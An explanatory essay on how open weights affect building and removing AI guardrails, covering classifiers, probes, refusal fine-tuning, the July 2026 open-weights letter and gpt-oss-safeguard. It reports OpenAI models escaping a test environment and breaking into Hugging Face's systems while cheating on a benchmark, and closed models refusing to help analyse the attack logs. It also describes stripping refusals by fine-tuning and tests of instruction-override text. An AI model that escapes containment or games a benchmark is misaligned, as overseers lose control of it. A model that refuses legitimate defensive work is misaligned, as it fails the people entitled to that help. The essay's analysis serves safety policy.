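# Whether releasing a model's weights makes its guardrails easier to build and easier to remove

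## What open weights give access to, and where a guardrail can sit

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are computer programs that continue a piece of text. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its provider controls, and customers use it over the internet. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss, has weights that anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Developers of both kinds of model try to stop them from helping with things like weapons and fraud. A guardrail is any measure meant to do this, whether it is inside the weights or around them.

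Someone who has a model's weights can build and remove guardrails that a customer of a closed model cannot. An industry letter of July 2026 emphasized the ability to build them, and Anthropic's chief executive disputed the letter within days. How much the two positions conflict depends on which guardrail is meant and who is running the model.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Young (2026) explains in *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?* that many developers use "open-source" only for models released with their source code and training data as well as their weights. Most released models do not include the code and data, so a person who downloads one gets the trained weights but usually cannot find out what the model was trained on.

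### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which is no longer near the frontier, has 116.8 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That is small enough to run on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of 2,880 numbers and passes the list through 36 layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the list. Slightly simplified:

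h(k) = h(k−1) + f(h(k−1), earlier tokens; W(k))

Here h(k) is the list after layer k, and W(k) stands for that layer's weights. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for each of the 201,088 tokens in its vocabulary, picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

The numbers in h are activations. They exist only while the model is processing a particular text, whereas the weights stay the same between conversations. Recording them after every layer gives roughly 100,000 activations per token, and these contain information about the text that may never appear in the answer.

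Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts each next token, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

W ← W − η · ∂L/∂W

In the training formula, L is the error and η is a small step size. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of processor time. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a much smaller set of data, so it takes correspondingly less processor time. The formula is the same whatever the examples teach, so it can be used to train the model on a thousand polite refusals or on a thousand helpful answers to the same questions.

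### What a download adds

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) classify access to a model by how much of it a person can see. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and look at the outputs. With white-box access, they can also see the weights, activations and gradients (the ∂L/∂W above) and fine-tune the model. There are many levels of grey-box access in between, such as when a provider also reveals how probable each token was.

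A closed model's customer normally has only black-box access, but some providers sell fine-tuning as a service. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example. The customer sends in training data, and the provider trains the model on its own machines. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, writes that the developer of a closed model "prohibits, mediates, or oversees" any change to it. Someone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it on any data without the developer's oversight. They can also read the model's activations at any layer, or alter them while the model is running.

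When users run a model on their own hardware, no outside company logs what they do with it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that reported on open weights in 2024, names healthcare and finance as industries where this confidentiality matters. But the developer also cannot see how people use the model or cut off someone who misuses it.

A developer can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version for every customer. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a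 month. Websites that host models can delete a file, which deters casual visitors, but anyone who already has the file can share it. The French company Mistral once released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that has no central server to delete it from.

Hardware puts some limit on who can misuse open weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the largest open models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. They add that one such group can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who couldn't have done it themselves. This seems right for models of moderate size, but people who download a stripped copy of one of the largest models still need expensive machines to run it.

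### Four places for a guardrail

The easiest guardrail to picture is a safety classifier, a separate program that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not allowed. It is often a small language model. It can check the requests going into the main model, the answers coming out, or both. Its builder needs only this text, not the main model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model can also add a classifier to its own product.

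A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations instead of its text. In the plainest version it takes the list h from some layer, multiplies each of the 2,880 numbers by a learned factor, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

If the probe's output, p, is above a chosen threshold, the system blocks the answer or alerts someone. The probe has 2,881 learned numbers, compared with the model's 116.8 billion. It reads the model's activations but is separate from the model, so whoever runs the model can leave it out. Only someone with access to the activations can build a probe.

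Trained behaviour is stored in the weights. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes a model on examples of harmful requests until it learns to decline them. A developer can also train the model from a written set of principles, called a constitution. Either way, a person who downloads the model and changes nothing gets a model that declines harmful requests. Removing the guardrail requires changing the weights or the activations, which is called tampering.

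A developer can also filter material on, say, dangerous pathogens out of the training data before training starts, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues explain that this differs from a trained refusal because no downstream user can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. Someone who has the material can still teach it to the model afterwards, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, cautioned in October 2026 that in protein models such filtering is "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Filtering also doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information in the prompt, for example by including a textbook with the question.

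People who write about open models disagree on whether text classifiers and probes belong on the list of safeguards. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an August 2025 post by the UK AI Security Institute, includes them. It concedes that anyone can trivially disable a safeguard outside the model, but counts such safeguards as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as something other companies can build into their products. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues leave output filters out of their catalogue of safeguards for open models because the filters are trivial to switch off. Both choices are reasonable, since the two works concern different users.

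### Developer, deployer and user

The developer trains the model. The deployer runs it and decides what surrounds it, including the classifiers, the logging and who may log in. The user types the requests. With a closed model, the developer is usually also the deployer. A business that builds an app on a closed model controls only what surrounds its app, not the model or what the developer puts around it. With an open model, anyone can be a deployer, and there may be thousands, each with a separate copy.

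A guardrail restrains only people who do not control it. This nearly obvious point settles much of the argument about open weights.

### A hospital and a fraudster

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that answers patients' questions on its website. It chooses an open-weight model to keep patients' messages on its own computers. A fraudster downloads the same weights to write emails that appear to come from the hospital's billing office.

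The hospital is a deployer, and its patients are the users. It adds a text classifier to enforce its own rules. The classifier blocks advice on doses and anything from another person's record, and it sends any message that hints at self-harm to a nurse. It runs on the hospital's server, so a patient with a web browser cannot switch it off. A patient may find wording that the classifier misses, but this evades the classifier without removing it, and it still applies to the next patient. The hospital's system administrator can turn it off in a minute, so it is not a guardrail against the administrator.

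The hospital can also add a probe. To build one, it runs harmless messages and messages of the kind it wants to catch through the model, records the activations, and fits the probe to tell the two groups apart. It could not do this with a rented closed model, because the provider returns answers but not activations.

The developer's refusal training comes with the download, and the hospital can train in further behaviour, such as sending questions about prescriptions to a pharmacist. But Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, so a hospital that teaches its model clinical abbreviations should test the refusals again afterwards. If the developer later finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, the hospital has to notice and install it.

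The hospital can add every guardrail except missing knowledge, which would require training a model from scratch. If the developer left material on dangerous viruses out of the training data, the hospital has to accept the gap. Its infectious-disease doctors might well find this a nuisance, but they could partly fill the gap by having the model consult reference works.

The fraudster is both the deployer and the user, so no separate deployer can restrain him. If the developer released a text classifier with the weights, the fraudster does not run it. No one else can attach a probe to a model running on his computer. He does encounter the trained refusals, because they are in the weights, and the model may well decline to write an email that tricks patients into paying a false invoice. He can then fine-tune the refusals away or look for a copy from which somebody else has already removed them,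 and with most models so far neither takes much effort.

Gaps in the model's knowledge would be harder for a scammer to get around, but scams require hardly any specialized knowledge. A fake billing office's payment reminder draws on the same knowledge as a real one's, and a developer who kept business letters out of the training data would end up with a model nobody wanted. Leaving knowledge out can only help against harms that depend on rare expertise, such as making a pathogen. It does little against scams, which CSET lists among the malicious uses of open models.

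If the fraudster rented a closed model instead, he would be just a user, and he could reach the model only through the provider's classifiers. He might word his requests to get past them, but the provider could notice the pattern in its logs, close his account and tighten the classifier for everyone the same day. He is also just a user on the hospital's website. If he tries to coax other patients' details out of the assistant there, the hospital's classifier and probe apply to him as they do to any patient, but they don't affect the copy of the model he keeps at home.

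| Guardrail | Open model: who can add it | Open model: who can remove it | Closed model: who can add it | Closed model: who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Any deployer | Any deployer, for its own copy | The provider; a customer, around its own product | Whoever added it |
| Probe | Any deployer | Any deployer, for its own copy | The provider | The provider |
| Trained behaviour | The developer; any deployer, by fine-tuning | Any deployer, for its own copy | The provider; a customer, if the provider sells fine-tuning | The provider; sometimes a customer, through that same service |
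| Knowledge never learned | The developer, before training | Nobody can switch it off; any deployer can teach the knowledge or supply it as text | The provider, before training | The provider, by further training; a user can supply text, if the provider's other guardrails let it through |

The entry about customers who remove trained behaviour from a closed model is an exception. NTIA and Tse et al. both note that people have used fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of closed models. But the provider sees the training data, can refuse the job, and can still run its classifiers on the fine-tuned model's outputs.

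Many people use open models through a hosting company that runs the model for them. That company is then the deployer, and its customers are in about the same position as a closed model's customers. They cannot remove its classifiers, and it can keep logs and close accounts. Large models depend on commercial data centres more than small ones do, so a fraudster who wants the most capable open model may have to go through such a host. Because the developer can no longer carry out identity checks and monitoring, Tse and colleagues look to hosting platforms and deployers to do so. These safeguards depend on the host's willingness to apply them, and a host can decide to serve a copy of the model with its guardrails removed. If a company rents out only the machines and the customer installs the model, the customer is the deployer.

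## The case for and against, premise by premise

The industry letter of July 2026 was a response to a Chinese model. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones, and officials in Washington began discussing a ban on Chinese open models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, reports that a White House adviser accused Moonshot of copying an American model by distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Eight days after the release, 25 companies and other organizations published a three-page letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, noted that the signers did not mention China or Moonshot, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads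 the letter as an attempt to talk the government out of a ban, and that seems right.

### Who signed, and what they sell

The letter exists in two copies with the same text. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the first 25 signers, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face, which hosts models for download. James (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. The list doubled to 50 within a day, according to Fast Company Middle East, and the newcomers included OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models. Microsoft's later copy also lists Amazon. Willison gave the total as 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft eventually closed the list at more than 270.

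Many of the signers stand to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it benefits when more companies run their own models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, which makes other customers more important to Nvidia. Replit sells a service built on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini he would welcome some "price pressure" from Chinese ones. OpenAI's motive is less obvious, but Forlini suggests it fears that officials will decide which models a company may sell, since the government effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market in June.

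Anthropic did not sign. It sells closed models, and a free model of similar quality makes those harder to sell. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, so they needed to show that they could make money. Axios also says that a company's source of income helps predict its position on open weights, although OpenAI and Google don't fit the pattern very well.

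### What the two sides wrote about safeguards

Most of the letter is about competition, cost and American leadership. The signers make their claim about guardrails in one sentence, arguing that open weights let a broad community "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time". They cite no study and give no example of such a safeguard. They also concede that a developer loses control of its weights on release, and that it is hard to trace or undo the changes other people make. They answer that closed models fail too, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot see, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

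Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he did not accept that open weights "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards", or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite at least as likely.

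The word "necessarily" is Amodei's. The signers wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, so he was denying a stronger claim than theirs. He says little to support his own view, that open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. He writes that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw them. Both are reasons to expect guardrails to fail against someone who holds the weights, but they don't show that guardrails are harder to develop. In his main example, he fears that a capable model could quickly help someone weaponize a virus while a defence would take years. That concern is about attackers and defenders in general, and would apply equally if outsiders were building excellent safety classifiers. He also accepts that research on removable knowledge modules may make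 open models safer.

Defenders do have a good example from the same month, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, closed commercial models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models on its own machines. The episode is evidence that a closed model's guardrails can hinder a defender, but not that open weights helped anyone build a guardrail.

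Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with chip export controls and action against large-scale distillation. Testing would burden both Anthropic and its rivals, but the other two measures would mostly burden its rivals. He writes that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal, and he opposed the ban, which would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest rivals from the American market.

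So far the government has leaned towards the signers. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported on 5 August that a voluntary federal review of advanced models would exempt cheaper open ones. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering open-weight models from US companies, and added that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. If Hess is right, even the most capable American open models would be exempt. The government had also not put any Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, over distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

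### The case for

Spelled out, the signers' argument about safeguards needs four premises:

1. People outside the developer can examine the model.
2. They find weaknesses that the developer missed.
3. They build safeguards against those weaknesses.
4. The safeguards reach the copies that people use.

Two earlier works make much the same argument in more detail. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Columbia Convening, a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. The participants, more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists, concluded that openness can improve safety by allowing independent scrutiny, by letting many parties fix problems instead of one, and by bringing more cultures into the oversight of models. Mozilla, which helped pay for the meeting, later signed the July letter,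 as did Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which employ some of the paper's co-authors.

As a small example of what access adds, the participants noted that testers need the probability behind each verdict to compute some standard measures of a classifier's accuracy, and the commercial services they looked at did not reveal it. They also pointed out that when a company has its own copy of a model, the provider can't update it unexpectedly, which can disrupt safety tools tuned to the old version.

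François and colleagues' survey of existing tools is less encouraging. Of the 20 content filters and related tools they compared, 13 worked only in English, and nearly all handled only text or code. Most training-time defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's training, were research prototypes. A company that rents a closed model usually gets some filters with it, but one that downloads an open model has to choose, test and install its own. The participants complained that developers had little guidance on how to do this. By late 2024, then, outsiders had built plenty of safeguards, but getting them into products was a weak point. Newer tools may have changed this.

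The participants mainly considered accidents and misuse by people with little skill, and set aside experienced attackers. That was sensible for a meeting about helping companies build products, but it means their conclusions apply to the hospital in the previous section and hardly at all to the fraudster.

The US government made a narrower claim in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which drew on 332 public comments. NTIA argued that a general-purpose developer has a vague task, because it must imagine every way its model could cause harm, while a company using the model for one purpose can be more specific. NTIA gives the example of an online therapy chatbot, whose builder can add filters for harmful mental health content that the model's developer might not have thought of.

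This is persuasive, but it only partly supports open weights, since the builder could put the same text filter around a rented closed model.

A developer could also get many of the safety benefits of release without making the weights public. NTIA notes that some developers might give weights only to vetted researchers. Those researchers could examine the model, look for weaknesses and design safeguards, and nobody else could tamper with it. But the developer would choose the researchers, and might leave out its critics. The arrangement also would not help a hospital that wants to run its own model. The case for full release therefore depends a good deal on how much useful safety work comes from people no developer would invite.

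Finding weaknesses has a downside too. NTIA warns that experiments on open models can reveal attacks that also work on closed ones, because the two kinds of model share properties.

### The comparison with open-source software

The signers support their argument by comparing open models to open-source software. They write that open-source software now runs most of the internet and showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. They expect the same of open models.

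If a program fails to check a user's password before opening a file, a programmer can read the code, find where the check should be, and add a line, and other programmers can confirm that the line does what she intended. Nobody can do this with gpt-oss-120b. None of its weights contains a rule about declining to help with nerve agents, so reading the file will not reveal a gap in the rule. People find gaps by trying prompts and close them by training the model further, which changes a great many weights at once and may disturb other behaviour. Since most developers also keep the training data to themselves, a file of weights is more like a compiled program than like source code.

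Researchers can see some of what happens inside a model. François and colleagues mention Gemma Scope, a set of tools that break down the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models into parts that people can partly interpret. These tools are useful, but they give much less insight than reading a program line by line.

A model's developer cannot force a corrected version on people who already have the old one. Maintainers of most open-source software cannot either, but their users generally install patches anyway, because the flaw exposes their own computers. With a model, the person harmed may not be the person running it. A hospital that wants reliable refusals has every reason to install a better version, while a fraudster will keep the version that refuses less. The analogy with open-source software therefore works reasonably well for guardrails that a deployer wants, but badly for guardrails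 meant to restrain the deployer.

Security tools make a closer comparison, because attackers and defenders both use them. Defenders use Metasploit, for example, a free collection of software for breaking into computers, to imitate attackers. François and colleagues quote CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as saying that security specialists generally think publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers, who would often get them anyway. This reasoning applies to AI models only if attackers could find similar help elsewhere and defenders could fix the weaknesses in time. Amodei doubts the second condition in the case of biology. A software company can often fix a flaw in days, but no one can distribute a new vaccine that fast.

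### The case against

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can alter the model.
2. Altering it is cheap.
3. People who mean harm will do it.
4. They could not get the same help otherwise.

The signers accept the first premise, that releasing weights involves a loss of control, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from it too.

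NTIA wrote that removing a model's safeguards takes far less money and skill than training a new model. This is true, but few criminals would train a new model anyway, so a more useful comparison is with jailbreaking a closed model, which may take only patience. NTIA thought that safeguards are easier to get around with direct access to the weights than in a closed model, partly because a provider can screen what customers send to a closed model but can't reliably do so once people have the weights. It also called for more research into how this difference in difficulty depends on the model's size and the attacker's skill.

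Whether people who mean harm will bother with open models depends on their motives and habits as much as on the technology. NTIA suggested that hackers may not want to spend time and money fitting open models into methods that already work. OpenAI had told the agency that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign governments who were using ChatGPT, a closed product, and NTIA inferred that such groups may use closed models even when open ones are available. This evidence is from 2024, when open models were much weaker. It is also biased, because OpenAI can see who misuses ChatGPT, but no one can count the people misusing a model on their own computers.

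The last premise is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do without it. NTIA counts a risk from open weights as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from similar closed models, from existing technology such as search engines, and from open models that people have already downloaded. This is a demanding test, and a release can add no marginal risk simply because someone else published a similar model a month before. NTIA adds that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another.

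In July 2024 NTIA found that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could get from the internet. That finding covered the models of the time and is of little use for judging today's. The agency concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions, and it recommended that the government keep monitoring.

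### What would count as evidence

All eight premises could be true at once. Open weights could help thousands of deployers protect their users and also help a few people do serious harm. Evidence for one list is therefore not evidence against the other, although people on both sides sometimes argue as if it were.

Two of the eight premises are true by definition, because releasing a model's weights lets outsiders examine the model and lets anyone who has the weights alter it. The other six are empirical.

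| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders find weaknesses the developer missed | Flaws that testers could find only with the weights | Most flaws turn up through ordinary prompting |
| Outsiders build safeguards | Tools that depend on the weights and stop attacks their builders had not seen | Tools that work just as well around a closed model |
| The safeguards reach copies in use | Surveys showing that deployers install them and keep them current | Most deployers run models with nothing added |
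| Altering the model is cheap | Low costs in money, time and skill, with no loss of ability | Defences that raise the cost, or alterations that damage the model |
| People who mean harm will do it | Crimes that investigators trace to altered open models | Criminals who keep using closed models or none at all |
| They could not get the same help otherwise | Trials in which people do better with the altered model than with closed models, older open models or a search engine | Trials that find no difference |

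Good evidence is easier to collect for some of these premises than for others. Researchers can measure the cost of altering a model in an afternoon or a week. Misuse is much harder to measure because there are no logs, and a lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that none is occurring. The adoption of safeguards is hard to measure for the same reason, although organizations that use them, such as hospitals, are more likely to answer a survey than people who use models for fraud.

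The policy question also depends on how one weighs many modest benefits against a small chance of disaster, so even complete evidence wouldn't settle it. Before the NTIA report, CSET observed that people facing this uncertainty tend to fall back on the benefits or risks they already cared about.

NTIA pointed out that most research is on models that developers have already released, so evidence of a serious risk might come too late for them to withhold the weights. Amodei proposes testing models before release. The signers prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which in practice means waiting for some harm to occur.

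The blogger Scott Alexander is also willing to wait, though he is much less hopeful about open weights than the signers are. In his August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he calls himself neutral. He accepts that anyone can download a model trained not to hack and retrain it to hack, and he doubts that open weights will last in the long run. But he values them as the only kind of AI a user can really own, and he thinks that campaigning for a ban now would use up political goodwill and fail.

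Alexander argues that trouble will probably start small. He expects criminals with open models to do billions of dollars of damage, and governments to then react, perhaps excessively. He also expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack would kill few people and cause a political panic. Closed models have been about six months ahead of open ones for several years, which should give developers of closed models time to see a danger coming. The main counterargument, which Alexander raises himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that a large attack may become possible before any small one happens.

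A ban after the first attack would also stop only new releases and would not recall the model the attackers used, a difficulty he does not discuss. Waiting is reasonable if the first dangerous open model is only slightly dangerous, but not if a single release brings a large jump in ability. The six-month lead offers some protection if someone tests the closed models for the danger and governments act on the results before an open model catches up.

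## Safety classifiers that read a model's text

Text classifiers are the easiest guardrails for an outsider to build. Researchers and companies have published many of them, so they are a good first test of the July letter's claim that open weights help people develop safeguards. Much of the evidence supports that claim, but access to the classifier's own weights matters much more than access to the weights of the model it guards.

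### Learning a rule from examples, or reading it

The older way to build a safety classifier is to collect thousands of messages, label each one as allowed or not allowed under a policy, and train a small model to reproduce the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a classifier built this way is never given the policy. It has to infer the rule from what the forbidden messages have in common. Suppose the moderators of a video game forum label several thousand posts and train a classifier to flag the ones about cheating. If they later decide to allow cheats in single-player games, they have to relabel the affected posts and retrain the classifier.

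Many downloadable classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, come trained on a fixed list of categories like violence and self-harm. This is convenient for a site whose rules match the list.

A policy-reading classifier receives the written rules along with each message. The forum's moderators could allow single-player cheats by editing a sentence, and the new rule would apply to the next post. They would need far fewer labelled examples, though they would still want some to check that the classifier applies the rule as they meant it. The main drawback is that these classifiers tend to be larger and slower.

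### Why a site's own rules matter

Most messages on most sites are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms produces a lot of them. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It installs a general classifier that catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The classifier flags 95 harmful messages and 198 harmless ones (2% of 9,900). Only about a third of the 293 flagged messages are harmful, so a nurse who reviews them spends most of her time on false alarms.

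The share of flagged messages that really are harmful is the classifier's precision. If b is the share of all messages that are harmful, r is the share of those that the classifier catches (its recall), and f is the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags, then

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

Here only 1% of messages are harmful (b = 0.01), so the false alarm rate f affects precision much more than r, the share of harmful messages caught. Catching every harmful message would raise precision only from 32% to 34%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 49%.

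One way to reduce false alarms is to make the classifier less sensitive. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe how this works in their own product. Their classifier is a language model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", and it gives each of the two words a score, z, before answering. The software turns the scores into a probability:

p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

The classifier flags a message if p, the estimated probability that the message is harmful, is at least some threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful messages through.

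A policy fitted to the site can do better because it can remove one kind of false alarm. Suppose 140 of the 198 false alarms are questions about anatomy or medicines, which a general classifier easily mistakes for sexual content or drug dealing, and the hospital writes a rule that allows them. If the classifier applies the rule correctly, 58 false alarms remain and the classifier misses no more harmful messages than before. The numbers for the higher threshold below are also invented, but the pattern is typical.

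| | Messages flagged | Harmful ones caught | Harmful ones missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General classifier | 293 | 95 | 5 | 32% |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 179 | 80 | 20 | 45% |
| Policy that allows medical questions | 153 | 95 | 5 | 62% |

Researchers usually report a single score, F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · (harmful messages caught) / (messages flagged + harmful messages)

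The hospital's general classifier has an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.75 with the fitted policy. F1 also depends heavily on how common harmful messages are. If half of the 10,000 messages were harmful, the same general classifier would score 0.96. Many test sets contain a large share of harmful examples, so a classifier can have a high F1 on one of them and still raise a great many false alarms on a real site.

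### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a policy-reading classifier with open weights, in October 2025. It comes in the same two sizes as gpt-oss, 120b and 20b.

The site's operator first writes a policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: an instruction on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not break the rule, and a few short borderline examples. It suggests 400 to 600 tokens, roughly a page of text, and advises against vague words like "usually". The site's software then sends the policy and the message to the classifier. The classifier writes out its reasoning, at a low, medium or high level of effort, and finishes with a label in the format the policy specifies. The label can be a 0 or 1, or the number of the broken rule with a sentence of explanation.

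The guide includes a sample spam policy. Under this policy, the classifier should mark "Buy gold rings here!" invalid because it is an irrelevant advertisement. It should mark a message invalid and escalate it for phishing if the message says an account is locked and asks for a password. The site's own software then acts on the result, for example by deleting the message or sending it to a moderator.

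OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by fine-tuning gpt-oss. OpenAI says it trained Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that takes the same approach, by giving a model policies and content to label and rewarding it when its judgement matched that of human experts. Over many rounds, these rewards make the model more likely to reason in ways that lead to the experts' answer. The fine-tuning for gpt-oss-safeguard added no material on biology or hacking, so OpenAI relied on its earlier worst-case tests of gpt-oss when it decided that the new models were safe to release.

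In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The closed model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and the two gpt-oss models from which the safeguard models were fine-tuned scored 32.5% and 32.1%.

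These percentages look low because the measure is strict. With ten policies, for example, a classifier that got each one right 93% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only 48% of the time. The differences between the models are more informative. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 11 to 14 points, while using the large gpt-oss instead of the small one added less than half a point. That is encouraging for outsiders, who can more easily afford to fine-tune a model than to use a larger one.

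gpt-oss-safeguard may have had an advantage in this test, since OpenAI supplied the policies and the correct answers and had also trained the classifier. On two public test sets the differences were smaller. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b beat gpt-5-thinking by about three points of F1 on a moderation set from 2022 and lost by about two on ToxicChat, a collection of real questions to a chatbot. OpenAI also kept a better classifier for itself. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% on the multi-policy test, and OpenAI has not released it.

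OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. It also says gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and takes a lot of computing power, which makes it hard to run on everything a large platform publishes. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the messages they flag to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

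The hospital could copy this arrangement by running a faster classifier on all 10,000 messages and gpt-oss-safeguard on the 293 it flags. gpt-oss-safeguard could remove many of the 198 false alarms. It would never receive the five harmful messages the first classifier missed, so the hospital should set a low threshold for flagging in the first classifier.

When gpt-oss-safeguard-20b classifies a message, the policy goes in the operator's part of the prompt and the message goes in the user's part. OpenAI tested what happens when text in the user's part tries to override the operator's instructions. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b followed the operator's instructions 51% of the time, compared with 64% for gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, which is not their intended use, but the result is still relevant because classifiers read text from people who may want to mislead them. OpenAI also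 warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented content that does not reflect the policy, so it is not a reliable record of why the classifier made its decision.

### The teen-safety policies

A classifier that reads a policy works well only if the policy is well written, and many developers don't know how to write one. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), the policies cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about media, and the organization everyone.ai helped shape them. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they don't contain all of its internal rules.

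This is a modest example of what the July letter describes, because developers can adapt the policies and add to them. everyone.ai has already written one on chatbots that encourage teenagers to rely on them too much. But the policies are text files, and OpenAI wrote them to work with other reasoning models as well as gpt-oss-safeguard, so a developer could use one without open weights by pasting it into a prompt for a closed model.

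### Classifiers that outsiders have built

*DynaGuard* (2025) is a better example of what outsiders can do with open weights than OpenAI's work with its own models. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, mostly from the University of Maryland with some from the bank Capital One, built a policy-reading classifier from Qwen3, an open-weight Chinese model.

The researchers built DynaGuard to enforce rules that no general list of harms contains. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a refund that its chatbot had wrongly promised, and no standard category of harm covers refunds. The researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000, including "Do not give discounts". They combined these into 40,000 policies and generated conversations in which a chatbot kept or broke them. GPT-4o, a closed model, then labelled each conversation one rule at a time, because language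 models judge a single rule more reliably than a long list. DynaGuard was trained on these labels to apply all the rules in a policy at once.

The researchers tested it on six standard safety benchmarks and on 543 new conversations with rules that did not appear in the training data. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

| Classifier | User-written policies | Average of six standard safety benchmarks |
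|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini (closed, general-purpose) | 70.1 | 76.9 |
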